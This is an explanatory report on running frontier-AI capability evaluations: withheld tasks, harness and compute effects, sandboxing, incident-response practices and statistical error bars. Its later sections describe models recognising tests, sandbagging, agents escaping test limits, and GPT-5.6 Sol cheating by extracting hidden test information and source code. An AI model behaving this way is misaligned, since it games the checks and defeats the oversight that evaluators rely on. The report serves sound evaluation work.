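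Withholding tasks prevents most leaks, provided that the evaluators also control what happens during testing. When they run a private task through a developer's servers, the developer receives the text, so they need an agreement that the developer will not keep it or train on it. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government. A public body can test every company's models on the same withheld set, which makes the results easier to compare.

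Keeping tasks private prevents outsiders from correcting them. Most of FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, which may help explain why so many errors remained. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample, keep the rest private and pay independent experts to check the private part.

### When a test stops being useful

Epoch AI explains that a benchmark can distinguish between models only in the middle of its range, because bad and terrible models both score 0% on a hard test, and good and excellent models both score 100% on an easy one. Models improve quickly, so they soon move past that middle range and saturate the benchmark. A saturated test can no longer rule out a danger in a safety assessment.

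Evaluators should start on a replacement task suite while the best models still fail a fair share of the hardest tasks, since building and timing new ones takes months. They should also run some of the same models on both the old and new suites. METR did this for 14 models in January 2026. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Anyone who compared an old score for one model with a new score for another would have mistaken some of the effect of the new tasks for progress.

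### METR's update of November 2026

By mid-2026 METR was trying two ways to raise the ceiling. The first was to find very long tasks that are still easy to grade. In MirrorCode, which it developed with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Evaluators can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. In its June progress report, METR said that current agents could complete such tasks even when the work would take people weeks.

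The other way was to set open-ended challenges. METR used eight in the June report, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did significantly worse on challenges that called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR again combined different kinds of task when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One of the five tasks was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

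On 20 November, METR published a fuller update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It covers public models and abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The horizon at the top end therefore depends heavily on judgements about how long people would need.

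Models continued to improve rapidly on tasks with checkable answers. According to a report by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is more than three times the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but the comparison is rough because the task suite changed.

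Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

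Models still made progress on evaluation design. Newsroom America reported that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design could presumably pass that bar without being one METR would want to use. However, Faisal wrote that no model had cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, so the press accounts differ on how close the best models came.

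The finding that no design was useful would be more informative if we also knew what share of human designs the same staff would call useful, since researchers discard many of their own ideas too. It is still relevant evidence about automated AI research, which includes choosing worthwhile experiments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### Whether the test measures the ability

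A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. It can lack this even with a perfect grader and no leaks. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts and found widespread weaknesses in how their makers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. They recommended defining the ability first, using a representative sample of tasks, and measuring only that ability. For example, if a biology test requires answers in a complicated format, a low score may reflect trouble with the format rather than with biology.

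METR's suite has attracted a lot of criticism on this point. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity. He objected that the human completion times came from a small, biased group of people. He also cited limitations that METR itself had listed: its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish mistakes. Real work often differs in all these ways.

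Data from inside companies gives some idea of how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks from the company's staff. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting the type of curve METR uses through the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about a work week on METR's new suite.

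Part of that gap comes from differences in measurement. OpenAI's staff may give an agent a vague or impossible task, and the agent's tools sometimes break. An hour of work may also mean something different if the reference person is an expert who already knows the project. Naam tried to adjust for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and still found that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. He calculated that projections based on METR's data were 33 times higher. The exact multiple is doubtful, because METR had not directly measured the horizon he used for comparison, which was projected from a general capability index.

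The type of work also matters, whatever its length. OpenAI found that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs its models. A single time horizon averages over such differences, so it depends on how many tasks of each type the evaluators happened to include.

Witkin's conclusion goes too far for some threats. Much of breaking into software is self-contained, and an attack either works or fails, so a test built on real programs can closely resemble the real threat. Automatic scoring reduces validity only a little there. It reduces validity much more for automated AI research, because an automatic grader cannot easily check whether someone chose the right problem. Evaluators assessing that threat need some tasks that experts mark by hand, even if there are too few to fit a curve.

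## Fixing the test conditions: model version, harness, prompting and compute

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on the software around it and how much compute it is allowed to use. Evaluators should fix these conditions in advance and write them down, because anyone who chooses them after seeing results can push the score up or down.

| Choice | What makes the score too low | What makes it too high |
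|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An early version that is weaker than the final one | An internal version that is stronger than the one on sale |
| Safeguards | Refusals that count as failures | Seldom a problem, but a test without safeguards does not show what ordinary users can get |
| Servers | A shorter memory or compressed weights | Seldom a problem |
| Harness and tools | The model loses track of its earlier work, or lacks a tool that an attacker would have | The tools do part of the work that the test should measure |
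| Prompt | Unclear instructions | Wording that suits only these particular tasks |
| Number of attempts | One attempt, when an attacker could make many | The best of many, when an attacker could not tell which one was right |
| Compute limit | The run ends before the model has finished | Spending that no attacker could afford |
| When to stop improving the setup | As soon as the result is reassuring | Only after a record score |

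Whether a tested version is too weak or too strong depends on what the evaluation is for. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI raised the published ExploitBench score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. A customer would need the lower score, while someone worried about theft of the model's weights would need the higher one.

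Safeguards can also make a model seem less capable than it is. If a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, an automatic grader may score the refusal as a lack of knowledge. To measure capability, evaluators need a version with reduced safeguards, or they can try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. They should record which jailbreaks they used and how well each worked.

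Outside evaluators often access a model through a provider's servers, which may run it in a weakened form. The provider may limit how much text the model can take in at once, or store its weights less precisely to save memory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends running a few tasks first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores.

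The number of attempts can matter as much as the choice of model. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 65% figure is right for an attacker who can try ten exploits and see which one works, but 10% is closer for someone who has to pick one of ten laboratory protocols without knowing which is sound. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten leading models, found that agents also often failed to pick the correct answer from their own attempts, so extra attempts helped less than they could have.

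### Bringing out the model's best performance

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance by improving its prompts and tools, giving it more compute, or training it further. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. But if evaluators try 30 prompts on the same tasks and report only the best score, that score will be too high, because the best prompt did well partly by luck.

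The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups. Evaluators use two to five tasks to watch how the model behaves, tune the prompts and settings on another 70–80%, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, that could mean 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final run.

These shares are a starting point, and they suit large sets of short questions better than small sets of long tasks. A suite of 40 agent tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, too few for a precise result. Evaluators can instead tune on older public tasks of the same kind and keep the whole new suite for the final run.

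Elicitation is never clearly finished, because someone may later find a better prompt. Evaluators should record every setting they tried, including the ones they rejected, so that outsiders can judge whether they made a serious effort or stopped once they had a convenient answer.

### Comparable scores and best scores

Evaluators who want to compare two models usually give them the same prompts, tools and limits. This prevents one model from scoring higher because someone worked harder on its setup, but the shared setup may still suit one model better. Evaluators who want to know what a model could do adapt the setup to that model, which makes its score harder to compare with other scores.

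The International Network resolves part of this conflict by separating the model's answers from the marking. The marking should always be the same for every model, but whether the prompts and settings should be the same depends on the purpose of the test.

A capability assessment often has both purposes. To show that a new model is weaker than an older one, a developer needs comparable scores, as does anyone measuring the speed of progress. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs the highest score it can get from the model. If the protocol reports only one of these scores, readers may use that score for the wrong purpose, as happened with GPT-6 Astra.

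### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers' models and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this condensing "compaction").

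These are some of the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

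The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap between them is still about 36 points. With OpenAI's context management and no reasoning effort, Astra did far better than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and cost less.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how a harness can have such a large effect. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but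 ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same kind of effect.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. As The Next Web pointed out, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement. Other developers' models can also gain from a better harness. With a harness built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to completing every level.

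Astra's Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a safety assessment than its Standard score, because anyone who pays for access to the model can use those features. An evaluator who had only the Standard score would have badly underestimated what Astra could do. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the conditions.

Reporting a best score also creates an incentive to keep rerunning a test until the score improves. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call this "benchmaxxing". OpenAI says that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between checkpoints, harnesses and runs, so the best of many runs will usually be somewhat too high. Publishing results for every configuration, as ARC Prize did for Astra, lets readers see how much the best score depends on the configuration chosen.

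### What happened when AISI raised the compute limit

Most agent tests stop after a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) tested how much this limit affects results by running frontier models with low and high limits on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. At each limit, it examined how often the models succeeded, how reliably and efficiently they did so, and how hard the solved tasks were.

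To calculate time horizons at different token limits, the researchers counted a run as a failure at any limit it had exceeded before succeeding. One long run can therefore supply results for all the lower limits. This method may understate performance at low limits, since an agent that knows it has few tokens might use them more efficiently.

Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results by about 25% on software engineering tasks. On mathematics and academic questions, where the limit rose to only 5 million, the gain was about 22%. Models could not solve about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks with fewer than 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

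The effect on time horizons was larger. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of frontier models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Low limits hurt most on long tasks because these need more tokens. AISI took 289 tasks and found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. This number rose with the time a person needs, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes people ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise faster than the fitted relationship, so they are at best very rough.)

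The compute limit also changed the measured speed of progress. Using the 2.5-million-token limit, AISI had previously estimated that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A 60% steeper trend divides the doubling time by 1.6, which would reduce 4.7 months to about 2.9, but this is only an illustration because the two estimates cover different periods.

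The trend became steeper because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A series of tests with a fixed low token limit can therefore seem to show a slowdown when the newest models are running out of tokens. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### How much compute is enough

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests that the returns from extra compute eventually shrink. The four agent systems it tested kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but each tenfold increase eventually brought a smaller gain. The study compared this with making separate attempts and keeping the best. Ten attempts are ten times as likely as one to contain the best result, so each tenfold increase in attempts brings the same gain. Several systems improved faster than this at first, but all of them improved more slowly by the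 largest budgets. An evaluator with a large token budget may therefore get better results from several separate runs than from one very long run, provided the best result can be reliably identified.

An agent can also spend its tokens on the wrong approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents that train other AI models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder tasks, the agents mostly used extra compute to refine their first strategy, although they needed a different one.

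A plateau may also come from the harness. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that longer runs stopped helping, but it left out methods that compress the conversation (compaction), one of the two features that helped Astra. Applying the same limit to every model can also favour one developer's models. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of judgements about scientific ideas, Claude models gained the most when the limit rose from 15 messages to 50, while GPT models tended to level off earlier.

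Evaluators can raise the token limit in large steps and stop when a higher limit no longer helps the model solve harder tasks. AISI is developing such a rule. If the money runs out first, evaluators should report the score as a lower bound. They also need to track partial progress, because a run of zero scores can look like a plateau. One of AISI's simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who tried 5, 10 and 20 million might have concluded that more compute made no difference.

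High token limits are expensive. At Astra's list price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, a 50-million-token run costs between $500 and $2,500 before discounts. But in 2024 METR recommended a budget of at least twice the cost of the human labour. For a 20-hour task at an assumed $100 an hour, that is at least $4,000, enough for at least 80 million tokens.

### Shared software and guidance

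Evaluators can avoid many mistakes by using existing software. Inspect, which AISI developed and released as open source, sends tasks to models, handles errors and keeps logs. Its components are separate, so evaluators can change the model without rewriting the test. It also comes with many public benchmarks. Moonshot, from Singapore, does a similar job. Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but two teams that use Inspect with different token limits will still get different results.

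The most detailed international guidance is the best-practice document that the International Network completed in July 2026. It recommends running small trials before the full test and keeping complete logs of both the tested model and any model that marks its answers. Each log should come with the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. The document also describes preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start working with the model.

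The document builds on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a public draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft is voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff, on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results.

Neither document settles how to test agents, even though the harness and the compute limit matter most in those tests. NIST's draft covers agent systems only in automated benchmarks. The International Network left agent tests out of its first document, although it thinks many of the same practices apply. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention in the next round of work.

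### Isolating the test

A model with reduced safeguards may carry out harmful instructions that the released version would refuse. If it also has tools and a difficult goal, a mistake in the setup could let it attack real systems, as happened in several tests in 2026. Evaluators therefore run such models in an isolated environment, usually called a sandbox, that can reach only the outside systems the test requires.

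Isolating a model from the internet also affects its score. The model cannot look up the answers, but it also lacks information and software that a real attacker would have. Evaluators can reduce this disadvantage by putting copies of manuals and common software in the sandbox.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. They are particularly concerned with unreleased agents that have reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The National Law Review describes five stages:

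1. **Prepare.** Give agents only the access they need, use disposable machines, and send network traffic through a monitored gateway to approved addresses. Expect agents to find any weakness. Start only when senior leaders accept the risk.
2. **Detect.** Monitor the model, the harness, the machine and the network, and keep the agent away from the monitors and logs. Plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent leaves its permitted area.
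3. **Respond.** Stop the affected run automatically, pause similar agents and cancel any passwords or keys the agent obtained. Preserve the weights and logs needed for an investigation.
4. **Recover.** Rebuild from trusted copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If it happened in training, avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.
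5. **Report.** Tell everyone whose systems were affected and meet any legal duty to notify the government. Share further details voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA, and with the public where appropriate.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected that the practices NIST published are written for the organisations running the agents and offer little to those the agents might attack. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but he is partly right. An operator that follows the practices will notify its victims, but they still need their own way to detect an attack. He also noted that the monitoring advice omits the accounts and access keys an agent uses to act on other systems. Evaluators who give an agent real accounts should therefore monitor those too, and be able to revoke them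 immediately.

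## Calculating how certain a result is

A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks has a measured success rate of 60%, but another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably give a different rate. Evaluators need to know how much the rate is likely to vary before they compare it with a threshold or with another model's rate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that many people who test agents publish a single run with no measure of uncertainty.

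### The error in a success rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The standard error measures how far a score on such a sample typically falls from the score on the whole set. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For 30 successes in 50 tasks, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 46% to 74%. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

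Running each task several times helps less than adding tasks. Repeats average out the model's inconsistency, but they don't reduce the luck in which tasks the evaluators picked. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. With 50 such tasks, the standard error is 7.1 points for one attempt per task, 5.0 for four attempts and 4.5 for ten, the UK AI Security Institute's usual number. More attempts can never bring it below 4.1. A common mistake is to count ten attempts at each of 50 tasks as 500 separate results, which would give a standard error of 2.2 points, about half the correct figure.

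### Tasks that come in related groups

The formula assumes that tasks are independent. Often they are not, because several concern the same piece of software or the same passage of text, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. Miller's correction adds up the results within each group before measuring the spread:

SE = √(sum over groups of (successes − expected successes)²) / n

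Suppose the 50 tasks come from ten software projects, five from each. At an overall success rate of 60%, the expected number of successes per project is three. If the actual numbers are 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the squared differences from three add up to 32, and the standard error is √32/50, or 11.3 points. The interval widens to 38–82%. The 50 tasks are about as informative as 19 independent ones.

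The effect of this correction varies a lot between tests. Miller found that it roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised the standard error by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

Evaluators can estimate the effect of grouping tasks before they build a test. If each group has *m* tasks, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, grouping multiplies the squared standard error by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compares such predictions with real results. On a set of school mathematics problems, *ρ* was about 0.74. A score based on 100 problems varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, *ρ* for tasks from the same software project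 was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 drawn at random.

Miller's correction is unreliable when there are only a few groups, because it estimates the differences between groups from the groups in the test. Qiu found that, for SWE-bench tasks from two projects, a related method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating *ρ* from other models' earlier results worked much better.

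### Comparing two models

When two models attempt the same tasks, evaluators should compare them task by task. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50. If the evaluators have only the totals, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100), or 7.0 points. The interval for A's lead runs from −4 to +24 points, so B could be the better model.

Now suppose the logs show that both models solved 45 of the tasks, only A solved 15, only B solved 5, and neither solved 35. The 80 tasks with the same result for both models don't help show which is better. Each task scores +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, so the standard error is √(0.19/100), or 4.4 points. Without any extra runs, this narrows the interval for A's lead to about 1.5 to 18.5 points, which excludes zero.

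The same variance, *V*, shows how many tasks a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need:

n = 7.85 × V/d²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With *V* = 0.19, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 150 tasks, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 600. The comparison above found a 10-point lead with only 100 tasks, which was partly luck. A test of that size would miss a true 10-point lead more than a third of the time. Miller's example has a lower variance of 1/9 and needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference.

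Few agent suites are near that size. With 40 tasks and the same variance, evaluators can reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. This is a problem for relative assessments, because evaluators using a small test will often find no significant difference even if the new model is clearly better. The developer should instead report the upper end of the interval for the difference and explain why an improvement that large would still be safe.

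### Why small tests need other formulas

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many specialised tests have too few questions for this to hold. They simulated thousands of tests with known true success rates and found that the intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, also performed poorly.

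The standard formula for a result's error is least reliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. In AISI's set of short cybersecurity tasks, only six were rated at eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The formula therefore gives an error of zero, even though six tasks are too few to show that the model would never fail on a long one.

For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both available in free software. They consider the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval too wide for general use, but it suits safety work because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. If the true rate were at the interval's lower end, a result at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of a result at least as low if the true rate were at the upper end.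 For the six long tasks, the interval runs from 54% to 100%.

### What zero successes prove

If a model's true success rate is *p*, it fails *n* independent tries in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 0 successes in 60 tries, the bound is 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, which gives 5%. Ten failures leave a bound of 26%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300. (These bounds are one-sided, because nobody needs a lower bound on a rate of zero.)

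The 60 tries must be independent tests of the ability. Ten failures at each of six tasks do not count as 60 independent tests, because the model might have solved a seventh task.

### One try or many

A 10% success rate gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries only if the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others also averages 10%, but extra tries do not improve its results. Evaluators should therefore calculate the chance of at least one success for each task separately, then average those chances across tasks.

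Which figure matters also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An attacker who tests exploits on a private copy of the target loses only computing time and can keep trying, but someone breaking into a monitored network may get only one try before the defenders respond. An agent with thousands of users might have thousands of opportunities to evade its controls, so even a tiny success rate would matter.

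Ruling out success over many tries takes far more evidence than ruling it out on a single try. After 60 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.9%, which gives a 39% chance of at least one success in ten tries. To show that the chance of any success in *k* tries is below 5%, evaluators need about 58.4 × *k* failures and no successes, or about 584 failures for ten tries.

The risk from an attack with several stages also depends on how much progress the attacker loses when an attempt fails. Suppose an agent has to pass four stages, has a 5% chance of passing each one per attempt, and can make 20 attempts in total, each at a single stage. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it finishes about 1.6% of the time. If every failure sends it back to the start, it finishes about 0.01% of the time.

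*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what evaluators can conclude when every test attempt fails. In its example, evaluators test four stages separately and see ten failures at each. If a failure erases all progress, these results show with 97.5% confidence that an agent making up to 169 attempts has at most a 1% chance of completing all four stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that 1% limit for only up to ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent would do no better at any stage in a real attack than it did in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

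### AISI's simulated network attack

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. No defenders respond, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

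In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

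| Checkpoint | Finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Later | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The success rate doubled, but these attempts alone do not establish that the later checkpoint is better. If both had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). An approximate interval for the improvement is −12 to +60 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and gives about a 90% probability that the later checkpoint is better. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

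There is other evidence of improvement. The later checkpoint finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. An improvement is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

The comparison hardly matters for a decision about safeguards, because three successes had already proved that the earlier checkpoint could carry out the attack. Even if its true success rate was only 7%, an attacker with ten independent tries would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The intervals cover only repeated attempts on this one network. More attempts would narrow them, but would provide no evidence about other networks or networks with active defenders.

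### Turning an interval into a decision

A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should compare the threshold with the upper bound of the success rate, since the average may be low by chance. If the lower bound is above the threshold, the model has crossed it. If the threshold lies between the two bounds, the result is inconclusive, and the developer can run more tests or apply the safeguards anyway.

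Suppose experts decide that a success rate of 20% on a set of hacking tasks would be dangerous. Evaluators test one model on 20 independent tasks and another on 200.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 of 20 | 24 of 200 |
| Average | 10% | 12% |
| 95% upper bound (one-sided) | 28% | Under 17% |
| Verdict from the average | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Verdict from the upper bound | Not ruled out | Ruled out |

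Model A's average is below the threshold, but its upper bound is above it. The developer can therefore clear only model B, even though B has the higher average. Under this rule, a small test puts the developer at a disadvantage, because they have to run more tasks or accept the safeguards. If developers used the average, a small test would benefit them, because it would more often miss a dangerous ability.

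The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns against reading too much into a negative result from a simulated attack, since a larger sample might reveal a capability that noise had hidden. However, a larger sample cannot fix a bad harness or a faulty grader, and no formula in this section accounts for either.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

With a threshold of 20%, evaluators can clear a model after 14 tries with no successes, 22 with at most one, or 30 with at most two. Used alone, each rule would wrongly clear a model with a true success rate of 20% less than 5% of the time. But if evaluators start with 14 tries, extend to 22 if the model isn't cleared, and then to 30 if it still isn't, they would wrongly clear that model about 8.6% of the time. A reader who didn't know about the earlier stopping points would see nothing wrong with the report.

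Evaluators can prevent this by preregistering the analysis. The Frontier Model Forum says a preregistered plan may contain the research questions, the test procedure, the scoring criteria, the statistical analysis and the format of the results. The plan should also specify how many tries to run, when to stop, which tasks count as related, and what to do with runs that crash. Preregistration makes it harder to search the data for a convenient result or to change the scoring afterwards. It also identifies the main comparison, which matters because evaluators who compare two equally good models on 20 unrelated tests have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

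The Forum says preregistration is sometimes undesirable because the field is young and evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. Sticking to the plan could then mean reporting a score they know is wrong. METR and OpenAI have found many faulty tasks, so this is a real problem, but allowing amendments is a better response than having no plan. Evaluators can run a small trial first, fix the faults it reveals, and then register the plan. If they find another fault during the full test, they can record what they changed, when and why, and publish the result under both the original and the amended plan so that readers can see whether the amendment changed the conclusion.

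## Checking whether the model recognised the test, cheated or held back

A well-designed test with a narrow interval can still mislead if the model cheated, recognised the test and behaved differently, or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Each of these problems casts doubt on different results and needs different checks.

| Problem | Results in doubt | Sign | Check | Limit of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
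| Cheating | High capability scores | The model passes without doing the expected work | Screen every run with a monitor, and have people review the flagged ones | The monitor may miss new kinds of cheating |
| Recognising the test | Good behaviour in propensity tests | The model's reasoning mentions a test | Compare with real use, and with runs that contain no such remarks | A model can recognise a test without mentioning it |
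| Sandbagging | Low capability scores | The score is well below what other evidence suggests | Train the model on correct solutions and test it again | It requires training access, and honest models may improve too |

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, the model extracted information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another task, it recovered hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

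The model's time horizon then depended heavily on how METR scored those runs. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails three honestly and passes the other five by cheating.

| How evaluators score cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave the runs out | 2 of 5 (40%) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
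| As success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours |

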